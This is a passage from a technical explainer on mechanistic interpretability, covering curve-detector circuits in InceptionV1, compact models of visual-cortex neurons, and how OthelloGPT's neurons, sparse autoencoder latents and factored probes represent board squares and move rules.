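Olah and colleagues examined the weights to see how the network computes a curve, which none of these tests shows. The first layers contain *Gabor filters*, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. The next layers combine these into rough line detectors, then better line detectors and small curve detectors. The curve neurons in mixed3b take most of their input from those line and small curve detectors.

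The 25 weights from a small curve detector to a full one with a similar orientation form a picture of the curve, with positive weights along the arc and small negative or zero weights around it. At each point on the arc, the full detector gets a positive contribution if the earlier layer detects a line or small curve tangent to the arc. Detectors for small curves of the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points.

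A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this detects a curve and not just a collection of edges. Five line detectors sit at points along an arc, and each outputs 1 if the image contains a line along the arc's tangent at that point. The curve detector gives each of them a weight of 1 and has an offset of −3. A complete arc activates all five, which produces $\text{ReLU}(5-3)=2$. A straight line touching the middle of the arc activates only the middle detector and its two neighbors, where it roughly matches the tangent, which produces $\text{ReLU}(3-3)=0$. The hypothetical stability neuron $\text{ReLU}(c+e-1)$ does the same kind of calculation with fewer inputs.

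The negative weights probably remove unwanted responses to curves facing the opposite way. Small curve detectors in the layer before mixed3b respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while the detectors in mixed3b do not. Suppose one small detector outputs 1 for an arch and 0.3 for a bowl, and another does the reverse. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{arch}-\text{bowl})$ then outputs 0.7 for an arch and 0 for a bowl.

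The same pattern of weights recurs across the family of curve detectors, rotated to match each detector's preferred orientation. A single curve-like pattern could be a coincidence, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce it at all those angles.

This interpretation is still incomplete. Olah and colleagues do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they also simplified the connection between the layers. The network first passes the earlier layer's output through a smaller set of neurons with their own ReLU. To get a single grid of weights for each pair of neurons, they ignored that ReLU and multiplied the weights of the two steps together.

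The detector's parts help explain some of its odd behaviour. It responds weakly to edges and corners, as one would expect of a neuron that adds up evidence from line detectors. Curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. One of the group's several explanations is that this is a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit. A stability feature that OthelloGPT computed from corners and edges might have similar flaws, such as weak activity when only the corner is occupied, so a modest response to corners would not prove that a latent is only a corner detector.

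### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

If the account of the weights is right, someone who knows it should be able to make curve detectors without training a network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, setting the weights of an artificial network by hand according to the algorithm they had found, without copying the trained values. The network had about 50,000 weights, and Olah describes it as hundreds of neurons across five layers, with a small Python program to fill in the weights.

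The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves much like the trained ones over a range of orientations and radii. The trained neurons do better on photographs because they tolerate changes of colour, brightness and texture that the hand-built ones do not. So the algorithm explains how the network recognises the shape, but not what makes this recognition robust. Some of the small, unexplained weights may contribute to that robustness.

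The hand-built network is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because it contains only what the researcher put into it. If lines along a tangent were not enough to detect a curve, or if the opposing curves had a different role, the artificial neurons would have responded incorrectly, and comparing them with the trained neurons would have shown where.

On its own, however, a successful rebuild shows only that the algorithm is sufficient, because a different circuit could produce the same responses. The case for the curve detectors is strong because the hand-built algorithm also matches the largest weights in the trained network. A hand-built stability detector that agreed with one of Du and colleagues' latents on every board would lack this second kind of support until someone traced the latent's inputs.

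Work on animal vision shows what evidence is available when the original weights can't be inspected. Cowley, Stan, Pillow and Smith published *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* in *Nature* in February 2026, according to a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory release by Diamond. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* reports that the team began with a 60-million-parameter network that predicts how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to images. They trained small networks to imitate it and removed every unneeded filter, which left a model of roughly 10,000 parameters for each neuron.

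One of these models describes a neuron in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, that responds to small dots. Six filters account for this size preference. Four respond to corner-like bends at the edge of a dot and excite the model neuron, and two respond to large continuous edges and inhibit it. A small dot activates all four excitatory filters at once and hardly affects the inhibitory ones. In a large dot, the bends are too far apart and the long edges trigger the inhibition, so the response drops sharply.

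The compact models had almost identical early layers, with filters for edges, curves and colour contrasts, but diverged sharply between the third and fourth layers. Like the curve detectors, the dot detector thus combines widely shared parts in its own way and relies on inhibition to be selective. In tests on the animals, images that a model predicted would activate a neuron most strongly produced stronger responses than 98% of randomly chosen pictures did.

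This confirms that the models predict the neurons well, but the six filters are part of a model of the neuron, not something observed in the monkey. ScienceBlog describes the mechanism as a prediction about which cells in the earlier areas V1 and V2 feed the dot detectors, which experimenters could test by tracing or stimulating those cells. In InceptionV1, researchers could trace the equivalent connections from the start.

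### How later layers use the detectors

The next layer, mixed4a, contains detectors for circles, spirals and surfaces that curve in depth. Olah and colleagues found that these use the curve detectors in the expected way. A circle detector, for example, can combine curves of different orientations, each at its place around a ring.

Neurons in mixed4a receive input only from mixed3b. A curve detector gives them a single number at each position, and they cannot recover from it which lines or small curves went into it. The curve detector has parts, but it functions as one feature for the neurons that use it. Other neurons in mixed3b may also pass on information about lines, so a circle detector could combine that information with the curve detector's output, but it would still receive that output as a single number at each position.

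OthelloGPT is harder to analyse in this respect, because a late neuron can read corners, edges and stability from the residual stream at the same time.

Weights show that a connection exists but not how much the final answer depends on it. Editing the circuit and watching the output helps to test this. Olah gives an example from the part of InceptionV1 that recognises dogs, which has one pathway for heads that face left and a mirrored one for heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. When Olah's group removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right.

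These later neurons combine parts in a second way. A curve detector needs most of its parts to be present at once, whereas the final head detector needs only one of two cases. A stability feature might use both methods. A disc on an edge can be safe because a run of discs connects it to one corner or the other, so the network could compute each case separately and then merge them.

The network also builds detectors for complex objects from simpler ones. A car detector in a later layer, mixed4c, takes input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows activate it when they are towards the top of its field of view, and wheels when they are towards the bottom, so it would respond more strongly to a car than to the same parts jumbled together.

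In the layer after that, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and it no longer has an equally clean car detector. Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so the network can use the same neurons for both and still distinguish them later.

In this later layer, the direction for "car" is a weighted sum of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The sum describes where the network stores the car signal, and doesn't show that the network detects cars by first detecting dogs. Only the weights coming into mixed4c show that it builds its car detector from window and wheel detectors. Similarly, if a stability direction in OthelloGPT overlapped with a corner direction, the overlap could reflect shared storage rather than a calculation from corners.

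### Ten detectors or one continuous feature

The original work treated each of the ten neurons as a feature. Researchers have since questioned whether neurons are the right units of analysis, but their findings have not contradicted the original account of how the network computes these ten.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers and tested their latents with the same kind of drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations between those of the known neurons, which no single neuron detects. The network represents these curves with combinations of neurons, so a search for individual curve neurons missed them.

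Gorton also used the autoencoders to study neuron 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The neuron might detect a shape that contains both curves, or it might represent two unrelated features. She found that it breaks down mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one for both. She suspected that the third was an artifact of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, while the two single-curve latents grew stronger.

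This supports the view that two features share the neuron, although the penalty would favor this result anyway, because rebuilding one curve from a single latent that points in exactly the right direction incurs a smaller penalty than rebuilding it from a mixture of that latent and a double-curve latent. Evidence that later neurons respond differently to the two curves would make the result more convincing. Gorton presents these findings as examples, not as a systematic survey.

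Similar curve detectors occur in other networks, and in more than one architecture. Olah and colleagues found them in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, all convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that the second layer of a vision transformer also has curve features. Each responds at a specific angle, and together they cover the range of angles.

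Because these curve detectors differ only by rotation, they may be one feature rather than several. Fel, Kowal and Byun re-examined InceptionV1 in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Their method rebuilds activations from a few *blocks*, each a small group of directions that switch on together, so one unit can have several dimensions. The accompanying paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), reports that a single block stayed active for curves at every orientation and captured them all as one connected shape. On this view, the neurons and the autoencoder latents are parts of a continuous representation of orientation.

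Some trigonometry shows how that can be. Let $\theta$ be the orientation of a curve in the image, and suppose that every detector has the same tuning curve $f$, shifted to its own preferred orientation $\varphi$. For a symmetrical bump, the tuning curve is a sum of waves:

$$f(\theta-\varphi) = a_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\big(\cos k\varphi\,\cos k\theta + \sin k\varphi\,\sin k\theta\big)$$

Every detector uses the same quantities $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$, and only their weights depend on $\varphi$. If two waves are enough, so that $K=2$, then four numbers and a constant determine the response of every detector, however many there are. The latents that filled the gaps between the neurons would then be new combinations of the same few dimensions. Any tuning curve can be described with enough waves, so the formula alone proves nothing about InceptionV1. The evidence is that one block,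 to which the researchers gave 16 dimensions, held the whole range of orientations.

Fel and colleagues found several of these waves inside the block. One peaks once per full turn, and another peaks twice, at 0 and 180 degrees. They use the second wave to explain why some families of curve neurons respond again after half a turn. The second wave also fits a result in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), which compared how features in mixed3b respond to rotated images. The responses of curve features repeated only after 360 degrees, but those of a line feature repeated after 180. A straight line looks the same upside down, so a line feature can contain only waves that repeat every half turn, while a curve feature needs the once-per-turn wave to respond differently to an arch and a bowl.

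A method that searches for blocks tends to find them, much as an autoencoder with single directions tends to cut a continuous range into pieces. Fel and colleagues describe such methods as hypotheses about how a network organises its representations. The geometry also doesn't show whether neurons in mixed4a use orientation as a whole or one angle at a time. A circle detector would need different angles at different positions, and it could get them equally well from a weighted sum over the block or from separate curve neurons.

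If the block is real, a detector for one orientation decomposes in two ways. The network computes it from lines and small curves in the previous layer, and within its own layer it is a weighted sum of waves that all curve detectors share. Someone who looked only at the directions in mixed3b would find the waves but not the lines.

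## Move-rule neurons in the Othello network

Some neurons in OthelloGPT combine the contents of a few squares into a pattern that matters under the rules, such as a line of discs that the last move has outflanked, much as curve detectors combine lines into curves. Because the rules determine which patterns are present on any board, researchers can write down the rule a neuron seems to follow and check it against thousands of positions. If OthelloGPT has a stability feature, the network probably computes it by combining squares in much the same way.

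### One neuron and its rule

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed that the network computes the board state by adding up many small rules, each covering a few squares. Their main example is L1N421, neuron 421 in layer 1 (counting from layer 0). If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, this neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Letters are rows and numbers are columns, so the three squares run down the board from A4, which is on the top edge.

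*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study that accompanies the post, describes how this works, beginning with a single move in one game. After layer 0, a linear probe gave "mine" and "yours" about equal probability for C4, and after layer 1 it correctly gave "yours". Neuron L1N421 supplied about 37% of that change, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from signals that the opponent had just played A4. The rule "A4 was played, so update the column below it" therefore explains about 0.37 × 0.6, or 22%, of the change for C4.

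But a move at A4 can flip discs along the top row or a diagonal without flipping any in the column. In 13 of 50 games, B4 and C4 were not both "yours" after the move. In six of these, one of the squares was empty and L1N421 stayed inactive. In the other seven, both were occupied but at least one was "mine", and the neuron activated anyway, pushing the representation in the wrong direction. The network settled on the right colour only in later layers. The neuron's activation therefore depends on whether the squares are occupied, regardless of who owns them, as do the stability labels of Du and colleagues.

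Let $p$ be 1 if the opponent has just played A4, and let $e_B$ and $e_C$ be 1 if B4 and C4 are empty. A simplified version of the neuron is then

$$\text{ReLU}(p - e_B - e_C)$$

which is 1 only if the opponent has played A4 and both squares are occupied. The case study traces the $e_B$ term to an inhibitory neuron in layer 0, L0N377. Three attention heads look back through the list of moves, and if they find B4 they send a large negative signal that keeps L0N377 quiet. If they don't, L0N377 becomes active and switches L1N421 off. The case study does not trace the matching check for C4. This is computed composition, with most of the parts identified.

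### Heuristics or one algorithm

Lin and colleagues call the network a "bag of heuristics" because they think its rules are local, independent and sometimes wrong. L1N421's rule, for example, does not carry over to other parts of the board. The probe's reading for a square also often changes back and forth between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if the network were adding up the outputs of many unreliable rules. They could not rule out that the network also learns a single compact algorithm.

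The later layers contain neurons for legal moves. Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. They looked for neurons whose activity matches one or more patterns that all make the same move legal. For 75.2% of the patterns, they found such a neuron in layers 4 to 6 with an F1 score above 0.99. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. In the last layer, removing one instead raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%. These last-layer neurons apparently suppress legal moves, perhaps to spread the predictions evenly.

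They also found "clock neurons", which respond to the move number more than to which moves the players made. Edge and corner squares are more likely to be legal moves late in the game, so the move number helps the network predict when those moves are legal. Clock neurons make it more plausible that latents 108 and 349 in the stability study track the stage of the game.

A commenter on the post objected that a list of local checks can still be one algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over the squares, and someone who saw only the processor's steps would see a long series of small checks. If a short description could generate all of OthelloGPT's rules, the network might be running a single algorithm in parallel. Another commenter pointed out that the obvious method, updating the board one move at a time, needs up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight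 layers.

The neurons combine squares whether the network has one general stability feature or several simpler detectors. But if the rules are independent of each other, the network is more likely to have separate detectors for particular discs next to particular corners.

### Turning neurons into logical rules

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules like these. They described each board with 320 yes-or-no conditions, which record whether each of the 64 squares is "mine", "yours" or empty, whether the last player moved there, and whether its disc has just flipped. They then used 6,000 games to fit a regression tree to each neuron. The tree sorts boards into groups by checking one condition after another, up to four in a row, and predicts the neuron's average activation for each group.

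In an invented example, a neuron is active when C0 is a legal move along the diagonal C0, D1, E2, F3, G4. The tree sorts 10,000 boards into six groups.

| Path through the tree | Boards | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| C0 occupied | 5,000 | 0 |
| C0 empty, D1 not yours | 3,000 | 0 |
| C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 yours, F3 mine | 400 | 1.8 |
| C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 yours, F3 not mine | 600 | 0.3 |
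| C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 not yours, E2 empty | 200 | 0 |
| C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 not yours, E2 not empty | 800 | 2.0 |

The next step is to divide the groups into "on" and "off", with a threshold that makes the values on each side as similar as possible. Here the groups with averages of 1.8 and 2.0 are on. Each path to an "on" group becomes a list of conditions joined by AND, and OR joins the lists. A square that is neither "yours" nor empty must be "mine", so the rule simplifies to:

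(C0 empty AND D1 yours AND E2 mine) OR (C0 empty AND D1 yours AND E2 yours AND F3 mine)

A researcher can now ask which neurons respond to a given pattern, and the program returns those whose rule is true for it.

The measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (a - \hat{a})^2}{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2}$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation on a board, $\hat{a}$ is the tree's prediction and $\bar{a}$ is the neuron's average activation. Suppose that on 100 of the 600 boards in the fourth group, F3 is also "yours" and G4 is "mine", so C0 is legal along a longer line and the neuron's activation is 1.8. The tree has no fifth question with which to separate them. If it makes no other errors, its $R^2$ is still about 0.94, even though the rule leaves out one of the neuron's three patterns.

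In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an $R^2$ above 0.7. The trees did better than two simpler methods, lasso regression and RIPPER. Lasso regression predicts a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of a few conditions, and RIPPER learns a list of AND rules for whether the neuron is on or off.

The comparison with lasso suggests that many neurons activate only when several conditions hold at once, which a weighted sum can't express. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because lasso lacks the non-linear step of an MLP neuron. A weighted sum followed by a ReLU would have been a stronger baseline and closer to what the neuron does.

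### What a good fit shows

A tree describes when a neuron is active, but not how the network makes it active. The tree would be the same whether the neuron combined the squares itself or received the result from an earlier neuron. To check the inputs, Singh and colleagues compared each neuron's incoming weights with the probe directions for the board. The conditions in the trees matched the strongest weights better than the conditions that lasso or RIPPER selected. This is closer to the evidence for the curve circuits, though it covers only which squares affect a neuron and not every step of the calculation.

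The fit also doesn't show what the neuron does when it is active. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best matched "G2 has just flipped". Two write "G2 is yours" to the residual stream, and the other two do something else related to G2.

High scores can also hide errors on rare boards, like the 100 boards in the example above. A related problem arises in *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which studies a transformer that handles several versions of the rules. The network represents the board the same way under all of them, and a small, separately computed feature determines which rules apply where they conflict. The network's behaviour on boards where the rules agree therefore reveals little about that feature.

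More than half of the neurons in layer 5 do not reach the 0.7 threshold. They may still be built from simpler features, but describing them may take more than four questions or a condition that is not among the 320. Parts of the network may not follow logical rules at all. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that attention heads seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, using something like a weighted average that favours recent moves and moves on which the disc flipped. A simplified version agreed with the real attention layers on the colour of 82% of discs. An average of past colours is also built from simpler features, but a short list of ANDs and ORs does not describe it well.

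### Testing the rules by intervention

In a first test, Singh and colleagues replaced every neuron above the 0.7 threshold with the output of its tree, one layer after another. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, accuracy dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. The network therefore relies on these neurons to predict legal moves, and the trees capture most of what they contribute. But the trees take the true board state as input, so this test cannot show that the network computes the rules as the trees do.

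In their second, more specific test, they chose two patterns of three squares that make each of the 60 playable squares a legal move, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. Both patterns were equally far from the centre of the board, and they randomly assigned one as the target and the other as the control. They removed the neurons whose rules matched the target pattern, then compared boards that had only the target pattern with boards that had only the control pattern.

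The control matters because removing neurons that promote C0 will make C0 less likely, whatever those neurons respond to. If they respond to any board on which C0 is legal, or if removing them just damages the network, C0's probability should fall about as much on the control boards as on the target boards. A larger drop on the target boards is evidence that the neurons respond to that particular line of discs.

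| Effect on the probability of the move | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share falling below 10% of the original | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share falling below 5% | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Share falling below 1% | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

The last two columns leave out the 12 squares around the centre. Singh and colleagues added this comparison after the central squares gave poor results, so the figures for all 60 squares are more conservative. On the remaining 48 squares, the effect on the strictest measure is ten times larger for the target than for the control. However, the average drop is only twice as large, and in about 92% of cases the probability stays above 1% of its original value. The neurons seem to respond to particular lines,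 but other parts of the network can evidently make the same moves likely. Singh and colleagues also conclude that they are missing some of the mechanisms.

Maar ran the opposite test, on neurons that seemed to detect which discs a move flips. For each move, Maar left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged and fixed all the others at their average activation. If the rules were the whole mechanism, the remaining neurons should have been enough to mark the right discs as flipped. This worked no better than fixing every neuron at its average, except in later layers, where many neurons had counted as rule neurons and so remained active. Maar calls this mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics account and warns that the code may contain a bug. The criterion for matching neurons to rules was also loose, so many matches could have been wrong.

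The two results are compatible. Singh and colleagues tested whether the network performs worse without the neurons for a pattern, while Maar tested whether such neurons are enough on their own. A network that adds up many overlapping signals could depend on its rule neurons and still fail with only those neurons.

### Rules for dictionary features on a smaller board

Zhang's trees for six-by-six Othello describe dictionary features instead of neurons. Besides the autoencoders, Zhang trained *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder unit represents part of the MLP's computation, whereas an autoencoder latent represents something already in the residual stream.

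Zhang's trees could apply up to ten tests in a row. The table gives the percentage of units in each layer whose tree had an F1 score above 0.99, and the percentage whose tree scored above 0.90. The percentages for 0.90 are calculated from Zhang's published counts.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
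| 0 | 58.1 | 84.9 | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 67.5 | 20.7 | 63.8 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 48.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 57.6 | 10.2 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 70.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later layers hold complex representations. The decline is steep at the stricter threshold, but at the 0.90 threshold the transcoder figures recover in the last two layers and the autoencoder figures rise before they fall. Many late features therefore follow a rule approximately, though Zhang notes that most of the last layer's trees are too deep for a person to understand.

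The comparison with Singh and colleagues can't establish Zhang's further suggestion that their fits were weaker because single neurons mix several features. Singh and colleagues predicted the strength of an activation with four questions, while Zhang predicted only whether a unit was on, with up to ten questions and about 700 conditions. Zhang also sampled equal numbers of "on" and "off" boards, which can inflate a rule's score when the unit is rarely active. Suppose a rule picks out 99% of the "on" boards and 1% of the "off" boards. In a balanced sample, its F1 score is 0.99. If the unit is on for only 1% of all boards, half of the boards the rule picks out are "off", and its F1 score over all boards is about 0.66.

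Zhang's interventions show that some of these units affect the predictions. In one experiment, Zhang swapped the activations of two layer-0 units, one for "the last move was square 32" and one for "the last move was square 18". The probability of a move that would be legal only after square 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another, removing nine layer-4 units related to an opposing disc raised the probability of a move that the disc made illegal from 0.02% to 7.37%, while removing an unrelated unit had no effect. That control is weaker than the one Singh and colleagues used, because removing an unrelated unit probably wouldn't have changed this move's probability anyway. All of Zhang's main interventions also come from a single game.

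One transcoder unit in layer 2 is active only at the very end of the game, and Zhang interprets it as a detector for a nearly full board. Its tree predicts that the unit is active when all four corners are occupied and the left, bottom and right edges are full, with an F1 score of 0.993. Both descriptions fit almost the same positions in the sample, so the tree is no evidence that the network uses corners and edges to compute the unit.

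## Board squares in the Othello network: separate directions, or squares combined with colours

A fact such as "b1 is mine" joins a square to a colour, so it might have parts of its own, although descriptions of move-rule neurons treat such facts as their smallest parts. The network could store "b1 is mine" and "c1 is mine" along two unrelated directions, or build both from something they share, such as a common representation of "mine".

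Each of the 64 squares can be mine, yours or empty, which gives 192 square states, and Nanda and colleagues found a probe direction for each. Singh and colleagues tested whether the network keeps a second copy of this information elsewhere. A three-way probe for one square depends only on the differences between its three directions, and these differences span a plane. They removed that plane from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on the rest. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three equally common states. This suggests that each square's state occupies only two dimensions. However, 33% is surprisingly low, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right nearly half the time on boards from all stages of the game. Either the test balanced the three states or the second probe trained badly.

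### One latent, or many narrow ones

Autoencoder results are less clear than probe results. An early search that Cao and colleagues cite found single latents with an AUROC above 0.9 for only 9 of 180 square states (excluding the four central squares). All nine tracked whether a square was empty.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, suspected that this was too much to require of a single latent. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on an Othello network and scored them in two ways. *Coverage* finds the best F1 score that any single latent achieves for each square state, then averages these scores. *Board reconstruction* can use several latents for one square state. It labels each latent with every square state that holds at least 95% of the time when the latent is on. On new boards, it predicts a square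 state whenever any latent with that label is on, then computes the F1 score of the whole predicted board.

Suppose that b1 is mine on 400 of 1,000 boards, and that four latents are each on for a different 100 of those 400 boards and off everywhere else. Each latent is perfectly precise but misses three quarters of the cases, so its F1 score is only 0.4. Together they catch all 400 cases without a false alarm, which gives a score of 1. The best results on the real network show a similar gap:

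| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap to latents that detect a configuration of several squares, such as "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3" in their chess network. Such a latent is precise for both squares but misses most of the boards on which either fact holds.

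Part of the gap may come from an arithmetic error. Karvonen and colleagues left out empty squares, so only 128 square states remain. Cao and colleagues reused the first group's evaluation code and report that it still divides by 192, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. If the published 0.52 was calculated the same way, the average best score is 0.78.

None of this shows that the network lacks a single feature for "b1 is mine". The sparsity penalty rewards an autoencoder for merging features that often occur together, and Othello moves leave whole runs of discs in one colour. The results also depend heavily on the choice of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on the same layer of the same network, with similar numbers of active latents, and board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

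A stability latent is hard to interpret, because an autoencoder could produce one that matches stability perfectly even if the network stored the squares separately and never combined them. For example, "a1 and b1 are both mine" is the usual condition for b1 to be stable, and it is also the kind of configuration that an autoencoder would merge into one latent.

### Multiplying squares by colours

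Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the 192 probe directions have parts in common. They used a *tensor product representation*, which Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for networks to store structured information. Each square $s$ has a vector $r_s$, its square embedding, and each colour $c$ has a vector $f_c$, its colour embedding. ("Empty" counts as a colour here.) If $y(s)$ is the colour on square $s$, the whole board is

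$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^\top$$

The product $r f^\top$ is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number in $r$ times the $j$-th number in $f$. The sum $B$ is the *binding matrix*, because it records which colour goes with which square. The probe calculates this matrix from the activation vector $h$ with a learned linear map $M$, and then scores every pairing of a square and a colour:

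$$B = M(h), \qquad \ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

Training adjusts the embeddings and the map until the correct colour gets the highest score on each square.

Take just two squares and two colours, with $r_{a1} = (1, 0)$, $r_{b1} = (0, 1)$, $f_{\text{mine}} = (1, 1)$ and $f_{\text{yours}} = (1, -1)$. The first number in each colour vector means "occupied", and the second shows whose disc it is. If a1 is mine and b1 is yours, then

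$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To read a1, the probe multiplies the top row of $B$ by each colour vector. "Mine" scores $1 + 1 = 2$ and "yours" scores $1 - 1 = 0$. For b1, the scores are 0 and 2. If the two discs swapped colours, the rows of $B$ would swap too, and the probe would read the new board correctly.

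The probe directions follow from the same formula. Each entry $B_{ij}$ is a linear measurement of the activations, so it has its own direction $m_{ij}$, with $B_{ij} = m_{ij} \cdot h$. The score is then

$$\ell_{s,c} = w_{s,c} \cdot h, \qquad w_{s,c} = \sum_{i,j} r_s[i]\, f_c[j]\, m_{ij}$$

In the example this gives four directions:

$$w_{a1,\text{mine}} = m_{11} + m_{12}, \qquad w_{a1,\text{yours}} = m_{11} - m_{12}$$
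$$w_{b1,\text{mine}} = m_{21} + m_{22}, \qquad w_{b1,\text{yours}} = m_{21} - m_{22}$$

Combining 64 square embeddings with three colour embeddings gives all 192 directions for the full board. An ordinary linear probe can still find "b1 is mine" as a single direction, but each of that direction's weights on the shared vectors $m_{ij}$ is the product of a number for b1 and a number for "mine".

Lee and colleagues compared these calculated directions with linear probes that they had trained separately. With 64 numbers in each square embedding, the two sets matched almost perfectly. As Lee and colleagues point out, this match was guaranteed, because if every square has its own coordinate, the formula can reproduce any set of probe directions, just as the small example can fit any four directions with a suitable choice of the $m_{ij}$. They also tried splitting each square into a row and a column,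 and a version with eight numbers for each can again fit any set of directions.

The factorisation is informative only if the square embeddings are too short to give each square its own coordinate. With 56 numbers per square, the calculated directions were still very similar to the separately trained ones. For most of their analysis, Lee and colleagues used 52 numbers per square and two per colour. Two are enough for three colours because the softmax depends only on the differences between the three scores.

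### How much of the structure belongs to the network

The factored probe with 52 numbers per square reached 99% accuracy, about the same as the linear probes, with 56,582 parameters compared to their 98,304. Cao and colleagues later trained a factored probe of the same size on layer 5 and got 99.20%, compared to 99.37% for linear probes.

Most of the reduction in parameters comes from removing a redundancy in the linear probes, and a smaller part comes from anything the squares share. The linear probes store three directions per square when two are enough, and dropping the third would reduce them to 65,536 parameters with no loss of accuracy. The factored probe has 86% as many parameters as this trimmed version.

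Lee and colleagues also checked whether any compression would have worked as well. They used singular value decomposition to find the closest approximation to the 192 probe directions using only $k$ shared vectors. Each direction becomes a weighted sum of those vectors, and the weights need not be products. At $k = 80$, this low-rank version has about as many parameters as the factored probe but was only 85% accurate. It reached 99% accuracy at $k = 120$, with about one and a half times as many parameters as the factored probe.

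The low-rank version was at a disadvantage in two ways. It uses 15,360 parameters for its weights, while the factored probe needs only 3,334 for its embeddings and can use the rest for more shared vectors, 104 instead of 80. This is a benefit of the product structure, but it means the two probes read different numbers of dimensions. Lee and colleagues also trained the factored probe to classify boards, whereas the low-rank version is a truncated copy of a trained probe and was not trained further. Training a low-rank probe with 104 shared vectors from the start would show how much of the gap is due to the products.

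In another control, they replaced the network's activations with synthetic ones. They gave each of the 192 square states its own random vector and added up the 64 vectors that applied to each board, so "b1 is mine" and "c1 is mine" had nothing in common by construction. A factored probe still read these activations with 99% accuracy. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network itself combines squares with colours.

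Better evidence comes from the square embeddings. Nothing in the probe's training specified which squares are adjacent, yet about 60% of each embedding's nearest neighbours belong to squares that touch its own. Lee and colleagues also grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart they are, and tested how well each group's average similarity predicts the similarity of individual pairs. Distance explained 54% of the variance for OthelloGPT and 24% for the random code, where the only source of geometry is that some squares tend to have related colours in real games. For a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen colours, it explained 3%, which is about what chance would produce when 2,016 unrelated numbers are sorted into 63 groups.

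OthelloGPT's activations contain some board geometry that neither the probe's design nor the statistics of the game can explain. Nearby squares have overlapping representations, which fits Baldwin's finding that an edit to corner a1 also changed the colour of b2. This is evidence about how squares relate to each other, but it doesn't show that the network uses one representation of "mine" for all squares.

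### Editing the board through its factors

Lee and colleagues also used the factored probe to edit the board inside the network. To flip a square, they change its part of the binding matrix:

$$\Delta B = r_s\,(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^\top$$

In the two-square example, turning a1 from mine to yours subtracts 2 from the top right entry and leaves the other entries unchanged. The researchers then found the smallest change in the activations that would produce the required change $\Delta B$, rescaled it and added it at every layer. On 1,000 test positions, the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the edited board with almost no errors, even when several squares were edited at once.

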